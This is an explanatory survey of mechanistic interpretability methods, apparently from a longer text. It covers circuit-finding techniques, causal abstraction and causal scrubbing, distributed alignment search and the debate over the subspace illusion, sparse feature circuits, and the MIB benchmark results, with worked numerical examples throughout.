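On IOI, Li and Janson found a circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220 from the full model. It has 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit that was about as accurate. They could train the constants for optimal ablation together with the mask, so they did not need to retrain the constants for every candidate circuit.

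### One ordering for every circuit size

A penalty of a given strength produces one mask, so comparing circuits of different sizes means training again for each size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train all sizes together by giving every component a single score and changing the size of the circuit at each step. Their algorithm, published in September 2026, works as follows:

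1. Start with a score of 0 for every component.
2. Draw a random budget k, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components, and a pair of matched inputs.
3. Convert the scores into mask values that add up to k.
4. Run the network on the clean input, mixing each component's own activation with its value from the corrupted run according to the mask.
5. Measure how well the network still gives the clean answer, and update the scores by gradient descent.
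6. Return to step 2.

At the end, the circuit of any size k consists of the k components with the highest scores.

Step 3 uses a soft top-k mask,

mask value = 1 / (1 + e^−(score + c))

where c is the same for all components and makes the values add up to k. A numerical search finds c. Here are the mask values for three components with invented scores:

| Score | Mask value, k = 1 | Mask value, k = 2 |
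|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Raising the budget raises every mask value but never changes their order, so smaller circuits always fit inside larger ones. The method is named after Russian dolls for this reason. The budget limits the size of the circuit, so the loss needs no separate sparsity penalty. The mask is smooth, so gradients pass through it without special treatment.

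The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so every component gets the same mixture of clean and corrupted values, and the random budget varies that mixture from almost fully corrupted to almost fully clean. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent from this start gives, on average, the scores from a version of integrated gradients, shifted to average zero. As training continues, the scores move apart, and each component's gradient increasingly comes from runs in which the most important components already have their clean values.

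The method assumes that a single ordering of components works for circuits of every size, which is not true of every network. Suppose component X preserves 40% of a behaviour by itself, while A and B preserve all of it together but none of it separately. The best circuit of size one is X, but the best circuit of size two is A and B. Arora and colleagues found some evidence that this is uncommon in practice: when they trained two older kinds of mask separately at different sizes, the smaller circuits were almost entirely contained in the larger ones. Training all those masks also took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution.

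The distribution of budgets also matters. If all budgets are equally likely, a network with 1,000 components gets a budget of 10 or less in only about 1% of steps, so very small circuits get little training. Arora and colleagues got better small circuits by drawing small budgets more often, but performance averaged over all sizes was somewhat worse.

In their main experiments, they trained the scores to maximize the logit difference rather than match the full model's. This objective rewards leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as negative name movers.

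### Pinning components so that they cannot compensate

If overwriting a component makes its backup take over, we can prevent this by holding the backup at its normal value. Philosophers who study causation call a variable held fixed like this a witness. In the story of the two rock-throwers, if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so we credit her throw.

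The same thing works in a small invented network. Component P passes on a signal, component B passes it on only if P does not, and the output is 1 if either is active. Normally P is active (1) and B is inactive (0).

| Intervention | P | B | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Overwrite P, pin B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overwrite B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With B pinned, P gets full credit and B gets none. Shapley values would instead give each one half, because B can produce the output when P is missing. Pinning is better for finding what produced the output on this input, while Shapley values are better for finding what could have. Pinning does not help if both components are normally active, because B then stays at 1 and keeps the output at 1 even when P is removed.

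Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, combine pinning with sets. For a set M of components and a set W of witnesses downstream of M, they measure

effect(M, W) = normal output − output with M corrupted and W pinned at its clean values

All other components recompute as usual. Researchers rarely know which components to pin, so the witness-integrated set effect (WISE) averages this quantity over many choices of M and W. The idea of averaging over witnesses comes from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). A denoising version restores M in the corrupted run and pins the witnesses at their corrupted values.

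They tried this on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, comparing the name movers as a group with their backups:

| Group | Ordinary noising | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backups | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Ordinary noising ranks the backup heads well above the name movers they back up, and using witnesses reverses the order. This fits the earlier evidence of self-repair, but blocking the backups may not account for all of the increase in the name movers' score. Pinning also prevents later heads that oppose the name movers from weakening when the name movers are ablated, which would also raise the score.

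Whether pinning reveals or hides a head's effect also depends on where the head sits in the circuit. If we pin every head downstream of a name mover, we still measure the name mover's direct effect on the output, which is most of what it does. But an S-inhibition head acts mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so if we pin the name movers, the S-inhibition head gets little credit even though it is a genuine cause.

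### Learning which sets do the most damage

Estimating WISE by random sampling would take too many runs in a large model. In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced JuntaLearner, which learns to draw sets with large effects. It runs like this:

1. Give every attention head an inclusion score of 0 and choose a starting set size.
2. Add random noise to the scores, and take the highest-scoring heads as the set to corrupt.
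3. Optionally, pin a random share of the heads downstream of that set.
4. Run the network and measure how far the output falls.
5. Use gradients to raise the inclusion scores of heads that would increase the effect.
6. Repeat with new sets and prompts, and move to a smaller set size once the leading heads stop changing.

For GPT-2 small, the set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. A large set can include both a head and its backup, so removing the set can cause damage that no single removal would. Smaller sets then help separate the heads that matter from those that were just in the same set.

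The network always runs with a definite choice of heads, and only the gradient calculation treats that choice as continuous. The final ranking uses the gradients recorded during training rather than the inclusion scores. This is because the training algorithm, Adam, adjusts each score at a similar pace whatever the size of its gradient, so heads with very different effects can end up with similar scores. The ranking also limits how much any single step can contribute, to keep one unusual set from dominating. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe these adjustments as engineering choices that do not follow from the definition of WISE.

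JuntaLearner corrupts the chosen set and looks for the greatest damage, whereas Matryoshka Attribution corrupts everything outside the chosen set and looks for the least damage. Both searches can succeed and still find different circuits, for the same reason that noising and denoising can. For example, keeping one input of an OR gate is enough to preserve its output, but destroying the output requires corrupting both inputs.

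Pinning was less useful in the learner than the IOI comparison might suggest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues analysed 572 training runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three measures of circuit quality. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three measures on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made circuits more specific to the task but worse on the other two measures. The default settings therefore pin nothing. The researchers cannot fully explain why the models differ, but the loss of indirect routes, such as the one through the name movers, may be part of the reason.

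The evidence for using sets is stronger. Starting with large sets and shrinking them worked better than training on one head at a time, on all three measures and in all three models. Each training step takes about the same time however many heads are candidates, so the method has an advantage in larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, while patching every head exactly took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, exact patching was two to eight times as fast as training.

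## Crediting directions and variables inside a component

A credit score for a head or layer shows how much that component matters, but not what information it contributes. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and one of its layers holds the digits of both numbers, the last digit of the sum and the carry. If we patch the whole layer from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25, the network may well answer 77 instead of 42. The layer gets full credit, but the patch doesn't show whether the network computes a carry.

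Patching single neurons often doesn't help either, because one neuron can take part in several variables and one variable can involve many neurons. Many researchers therefore assume that networks represent variables as directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another.

### Causal abstraction

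Causal abstraction starts from a small algorithm with named variables. For addition, the algorithm could add the ones digits, set the carry to 1 if the total is at least 10, and then add the tens digits and the carry. An alignment matches each variable to a part of the network and translates that part's activations into values of the variable.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state into the algorithm's variables always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

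To test the carry, we use a base input, 17 + 25, and a source input, 30 + 47. The base has a carry of 1 because 7 + 5 = 12, and the source has a carry of 0. With the source's carry, the base's tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and its ones digit stays at 2, so the algorithm gives 32. We then patch the part of the network that supposedly holds the carry and check whether the network outputs 32. The two inputs normally give 42 and 77, so an output of 32 can't come from copying the source's answer.

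| Base | Source | Carry from source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | 0 | 32 |
| 17 + 25 | 28 + 36 | 1 | 42 |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | 1 | 87 |

The second swap should change nothing, because both inputs have a carry of 1. It tests whether the chosen part also holds something else that matters, such as the tens digits.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the algorithm's answer:

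accuracy = number of matching answers / number of swaps

If the network answers 32, 42 and 77 in the three cases, its accuracy is 2/3. The choice of pairs affects this figure. If the network adds correctly and 80% of the pairs had equal carries, a part with no effect on the output would score 80%.

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that perfectly matches an algorithm. The network receives four shapes and outputs "true" if the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. The algorithm computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so the researchers could check every swap of either equality, and every swap of both from two different sources. In one swap, the base was pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the source was square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. The answer for both inputs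 is "false", but replacing the base's second equality with the source's correctly changed the output to "true".

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers. An algorithm can therefore score 100% even if it includes invented steps that never affect the answer.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test a complete hypothesis about how a network produces a behaviour. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of a simpler algorithm, and a correspondence between them. The test makes every activation replacement that the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same.

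Suppose a network receives three numbers and should answer "true" if either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows these replacements:

- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 there too.
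- C's activation can come from any input.
- D's activation can come from any input with a first or second number above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
- The second and third numbers that feed into A can be random, because A should need only the first.

Causal scrubbing makes such replacements together in a single run, working backwards from the output. At each step, it samples an input that has the same value of the relevant variable as the current one, and a random input for everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. One run can therefore combine activations from many inputs. Researchers then compare the network's average performance with and without the replacements.

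Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. It hypothesized that two heads test whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third tests whether the nesting depth ever falls below zero. Researchers can start with a broad hypothesis like this and make it more specific, checking at each stage whether the model still performs well.

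### Where the two tests disagree

Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the answer. For example, it would never move the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25, because the two carries differ. Geiger and colleagues point out that the method uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm. It therefore can't test whether changing a variable changes the answer in the predicted way.

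This lets some uninformative hypotheses pass. For example, if the hypothesis is that every part of the addition network holds both numbers in full, only an identical input counts as equivalent, so the replacements change nothing and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. An interchange intervention could expose the mistake. Swapping one of these parts would give 77 if the output were computed from both numbers in that part, but 32 if the part holds only the carry.

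Causal scrubbing can also reject hypotheses that interchange interventions accept. It gives each path through the network its own copy of the input, as some versions of path patching do, so it can test mixtures of activations that ordinary swaps can't produce.

The scoring also differs, because causal scrubbing compares averages while interchange intervention accuracy checks each answer separately. Errors can cancel in an average. If a network gets 80 of 100 answers right, and scrubbing makes 20 of those wrong but corrects the 20 that were wrong before, the average is still 80% even though 40 answers changed.

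### Distributed alignment search

Both tests need a proposed alignment, and the right one may not follow the boundaries between neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) with a network that computes "p and q". The network codes "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, and stores the result in two neurons, H1 and H2. It answers "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8.

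Let the base be p = 0, q = 1, and let the source be p = 1, q = 1. Swapping p should change the answer to "true".

| Swap | H1 | H2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Neuron H1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| p, after undoing the rotation | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Swapping H1 fails because each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. We can then swap p alone and rotate the result forward before the network continues.

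In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it as follows:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a place in the network, and the number of coordinates, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. Make many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, use the algorithm to work out the answer after the variable is swapped.
3. Run the network on both inputs and apply the same rotation to their activations at the chosen place.
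4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Undo the rotation and let the rest of the network run.
6. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. A rotation loses no information, so if the base and the source are the same input, steps 3 to 5 leave the activation unchanged.

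Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network trained on the equality task. In its first layer, DAS found directions for the two equalities with 100% accuracy. Searching over groups of neurons reached at most 60%, where chance is 50%. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the training pairs, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy. No smaller set of directions within those for the first equality held the identity of the first object. This suggests that the network had computed the equality itself rather than just storing the objects.

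The researchers also returned to the BERT experiment on sentence pairs that differ by one word. DAS found directions in layer 9 that matched the relation between the two words with 100% accuracy. But the researchers could then split these directions almost perfectly into two sets, one for each word's identity. BERT had stored the two identities separately, and later layers could still work out the relation from them. So even perfect accuracy for a variable doesn't prove that the network has already computed it at that point.

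DAS can also find structure in untrained networks. On the equality task, it could not raise accuracy above chance in small random networks, but it did in random networks with far more hidden neurons than inputs, because it had many more directions to choose from.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping a direction can produce the predicted answer by a route the network does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that stores a number x in three neurons, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x. Only the third neuron passes x to the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected but always zero, so they call it dormant.

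Let x be 1 in the base and 5 in the source. The last row swaps a single direction that combines h1 and h2 equally.

| Swap | h1, h2, h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction combining h1 and h2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Swapping the combined direction has the same effect as swapping h3, although neither h1 nor h2 normally carries x to the output. The source and base differ by 4 in h1. The swap applies half of that difference to h1 and the other half to h2, which activates h2, the dormant neuron.

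Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find one direction for the S-inhibition heads' position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and another inside that layer's MLP. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside it have no effect on its output.

They swapped activations between sentences with the two names in opposite orders and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. A score of 100% means the preference for the correct name is gone on average, and a higher score means it has reversed.

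| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Swapping the direction inside the MLP has a large effect, but swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that can't reach the output also removes most of the effect. The residual stream direction passes both checks. Its disconnected part is the part that the three name movers' queries can't read, which makes the test looser because other heads might read it. But the direction is close to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, which is good evidence that the network uses it.

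The researchers tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names can't explain the result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. This makes it hard to treat such a direction's effect as evidence that the MLP learned to pass on the position of the names.

The same problem affects factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found that swapping an MLP activation in GPT-2 XL along a single direction could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, but swapping the whole activation had almost no effect. They also showed that a well-known method for editing facts, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, is often nearly equivalent to intervening on a single direction. This could explain why such edits work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

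### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that a good representation may include some of that variation. So if the effect disappears when we remove the ignored part of a direction, that doesn't show the direction was spurious.

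They apply the test to h3, the neuron that actually carries x in the small example. The output depends only on 2 × h2 + h3, so the disconnected part of a direction is the part that leaves this sum unchanged. Removing that part from the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

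This calculation depends on leaving the shorter vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, because the output depends on only one direction in this network. The test doesn't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are artificial here, since rotating the three neurons can make the illusory direction play the role of h3. In GPT-2, a rotation like that would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it.

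Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. Intervening on the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing. They warn that the share of the logit difference removed can be large even when the probabilities barely change. For example, moving the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the difference. Makelov and colleagues prefer that measure because several components usually contribute to the same task, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own.

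The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that always produced the source's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones.

When they repeated the IOI experiment, they got nearly the same figures, with about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also found that the position signal involves several heads at once. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, and that layer's two S-inhibition heads together scored less than 20%.

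Both groups therefore agree that the MLP carries little or no information about the names' positions. They disagree about whether a partial effect there is misleading or just a fact about the network's geometry. (Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.) Under either interpretation, comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole activation helps assign credit. If swapping the direction has a large effect and swapping the entire component does not, the direction's score measures what the component can do when we intervene, which may differ from what it normally does.

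### Non-linear alignments

DAS uses rotations, so it can find only variables that lie along straight directions. Some variables may have a more complicated code. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the alignment can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, under five conditions:

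- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has activations that can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network and the algorithm both solve the task.

The proof works because a flexible enough alignment can compute the algorithm itself. If every input produces a unique activation, the alignment can identify 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 from their activations. It can then arrange its coordinates so that replacing the first sum's carry with the second's maps back to an activation that makes the network answer 32, even if the network never computes a carry.

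Sutter and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. They used IOI sentences, with the order of the names as the variable, and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Alignments found with the reversible network reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task. With rotations, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

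The flexible alignments also removed information about which layers contain the relevant directions. On the equality task, rotations worked well in the first layer and much less well in the third, which suggests that these directions are in the early layers. With non-linear alignments, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer.

The theorem shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that training will find one that works on new inputs. When the training and test sentences used different names, the IOI alignments failed. Testing on new names therefore catches at least some alignments that fit only their training examples. Restricting the alignment to rotations also helps, but it doesn't solve the problem if the network uses a non-linear code. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations when there is good reason to expect straight directions. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide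 how much flexibility to allow.

### Sparse features and attribution graphs

DAS needs a proposed variable before it can start. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without one. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero on any given input, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total size of the features

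where λ sets how strongly to favour short lists. Geiger and colleagues point out that the reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so a sparse autoencoder only approximates the network's activations.

How we treat the error affects the result of an intervention. Suppose the activation is (4, 1), and the autoencoder describes it as 3 units of feature P along (1, 0) and 1 unit of feature Q along (0, 1). The reconstruction is (3, 1), which leaves an error of (1, 0). If we set P to zero and use the new reconstruction, the activation becomes (0, 1), so we have removed both P and the error. If we add the error back, the activation becomes (1, 1), so we have removed only P.

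The original network's later layers then process (1, 1), so any change in the output is a real effect of the intervention. The autoencoder provides both the feature (1, 0) and the estimate that the activation contains 3 units of it. Another autoencoder might divide the same activation differently. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, and an effect on the output doesn't confirm that the name is right.

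A sparse feature circuit uses these features as its components. Researchers estimate each feature's effect on the output with attribution patching or integrated gradients, keep the features with the largest effects, and estimate the connections between them in the same way. They include the autoencoders' errors as extra components because the features may miss important information. The circuit for numbered lists in Pythia-70M, discussed earlier, is an example.

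Attribution graphs rely more heavily on a trained substitute. They replace MLP layers with transcoders, networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a small number of features. For a given prompt, researchers fix the attention weights and the rescaling at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the token codes and error terms. If an earlier feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.6 into a later one, the edge between them is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

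These edges exactly describe the substitute on that prompt. They don't explain why the attention heads attended where they did, because the method holds the attention weights fixed. They may also describe a different computation from the one in the original MLP layers, even if the outputs agree.

Researchers can test part of a graph by intervening on the original network. Suppose a graph for "The currency of the country with the Colosseum is the" contains a feature for Italy that supports the answer "euro". We can subtract that feature's direction from the original network's activations and add a direction for Japan. If the answer changes to "yen", that is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the country at this point, but it doesn't confirm the graph's other edges.

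| Method | Causal test on the original network | What depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | Swapping the chosen directions | Which directions to swap |
| Intervention on a sparse feature, with the error kept | Adding or removing the feature's direction | The direction and the amount present |
| Sparse feature circuit | Exact patching of the selected features | The features and the estimates used to select them |
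| Attribution graph | Follow-up interventions on selected features | The features and every edge between them |

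## Benchmarks that compare the methods

Most comparisons so far come from researchers who were introducing their own method and chose the tasks, models and measures themselves. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) so that researchers could compare methods on the same tests. One of its two tracks covers methods that find circuits, and the other covers methods that find where a network stores a particular variable, such as the carry in addition.

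### Tasks, models and a known circuit

Both tracks use the same four tasks:

- IOI, with 40,000 sentences.
- Addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, with about 75,000 questions.
- Multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with 260 examples. The prompt itself states the colour, so the model only has to pick the matching letter.
- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, with about 5,000 easy and 2,500 hard ones.

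Researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic in detail. Mueller and colleagues added the other two tasks, which hardly anyone had studied, because methods that improve on the same few tasks every year may not be improving in general.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The benchmark leaves out some combinations of model and task because the model can't do the task. GPT-2 small, for example, answers only 6% of the colour questions correctly. This leaves 12 combinations for circuits, counting addition and subtraction separately.

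Every prompt has a fixed set of altered versions. For example, "The sum of 27 and 64 is" has a version with two random numbers, and others that change a single digit or whether the addition involves a carry. Researchers can develop methods on public data, then upload results to an online leaderboard that scores them on hidden examples. The hidden sentences for indirect object identification (IOI) use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

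Nobody knows the correct circuits in these four models for certain. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads, to do the IOI task using a simplified version of the known circuit. They followed the approach of InterpBench, an earlier collection of networks with built-in circuits. In the small transformer, they can check directly whether a method gives the circuit's edges higher scores than the other edges. They measure the probability that a random edge from the circuit outscores a random edge from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

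### Two ways to score a circuit

For the other models, the benchmark measures how well a circuit works when everything outside it takes its value from the altered prompt:

faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_empty) / (M_full − M_empty)

M is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus the logit of the altered prompt's answer. M_full is its value in the unmodified model, and M_empty is its value when every component is overwritten. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit has the same average logit difference as the full model.

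Faithfulness can go above 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. This is a problem if the circuit is meant to describe everything the model does, but it doesn't matter much if the goal is to find which components help with a task. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both purposes, sometimes in the same study, so they defined two measures.

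The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the model's edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0. In practice, the benchmark uses ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and estimates the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which averages neighbouring values and multiplies by the distance between them.

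Suppose we measure only sizes 0, 0.5 and 1, and two methods produce these curves:

| Method | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

For method A, CPR is 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 + 0.5 × (1 + 1)/2 = 0.75. For method B, it is 0.5 × (0 + 2)/2 + 0.5 × (2 + 1)/2 = 1.25. The distances from 1 at the three sizes are 1, 0 and 0 for A and 1, 1 and 0 for B, which gives the CMD values. Method B's half-sized circuit scores twice as high as the full model, which makes B better than A by CPR but worse by CMD.

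Mueller and colleagues also build the circuits differently for the two measures. For CPR, they keep the edges with the highest scores, which leaves out edges that hurt performance. For CMD, they keep the edges with the largest absolute scores, whether they help or hurt performance.

### The circuit results

On average, EAP-IG did best on both measures. The benchmark calls it EAP-IG-inputs, to distinguish it from EAP-IG-activations, which blends the activations instead of the input embeddings. EAP-IG-activations was close behind on CMD but needs separate runs for every layer. Here are some of the results, with CMD in the first three columns and the score on the known circuit in the last:

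| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

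Exact edge patching measures the effects that EAP only estimates, but its results were surprisingly mixed. It came first on IOI in GPT-2 small, but did much worse than EAP in Qwen-2.5 and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and partly because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are overwritten together. But EAP also scores edges separately, so testing them that way doesn't explain why exact patching did worse than EAP. The smaller number of examples probably mattered more.

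The methods also rank differently on the known circuit than on the other tests. EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall, scored slightly lower there than plain EAP. This test uses one small network trained in an unusual way, so it shouldn't count for too much, but it is the only one in the benchmark with a known right answer.

Mueller and colleagues also compared replacement values by running EAP with each of them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with trained constants (optimal ablation). They expected counterfactual values to do best because the benchmark uses them to test the circuits. The result is therefore good evidence for finding a circuit with the same kind of replacement value that will be used to test it, but not for counterfactual ablation in general. On the known circuit, averages and trained constants did slightly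 better than counterfactual values. The comparison is also a little unfair to optimal ablation, because Mueller and colleagues trained the constants beforehand, while Li and Janson recommend training them together with the mask.

Methods that score neurons instead of edges generally did badly on CMD, partly because of how the benchmark measures size. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and each of its neurons counts as a proportional share of them. But on the colour questions in Llama-3.1, neuron scores from integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method, at 1.87. Their CMD was 0.33, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs, which means much of that CPR came from overshooting.

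Some methods needed too much time or memory to be included in every part of the comparison. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week to run, which excluded exact edge patching and optimal ablation on the larger models. Uniform gradient sampling needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte graphics processor has.

### The variable results

The main measure in the track for variables is interchange intervention accuracy. This track uses the four tasks above and RAVEL, a dataset about the country, continent and language of cities. A method should be able to change a city's continent, for example, without changing its language.

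Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions, with a trained mask that selects from ready-made features. The features were either single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or features from published sparse autoencoders. They also tried swapping the whole activation. The table gives average accuracy across layers, in per cent:

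| What they swapped | Position of the right option, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 44 | 48 | 35 |

DAS did best on most variables. This is not very surprising, because it is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions, while the others can only choose among existing ones. More surprisingly, the autoencoder features did no better than single neurons, and often did worse, even though they come from a large separate training effort meant to find more meaningful units. This result applies to variables that researchers had already named, so an autoencoder might still be useful for finding a variable that nobody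 had thought of.

No method found the carry convincingly. Results were at chance in Gemma-2, and in Llama-3.1 DAS reached 65% at the best layer. The models may not compute a carry, or they may store it in a way that linear directions can't capture. Llama-3.1 tokenizes a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 tokenizes each digit separately, which may explain the difference in results.

### The 2025 shared task

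*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition that used MIB to compare new methods. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding variables.

Much of the progress on circuits came from making better use of existing scores. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a run of edge pruning that started from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. On IOI, the averaged scores gave a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG-inputs.

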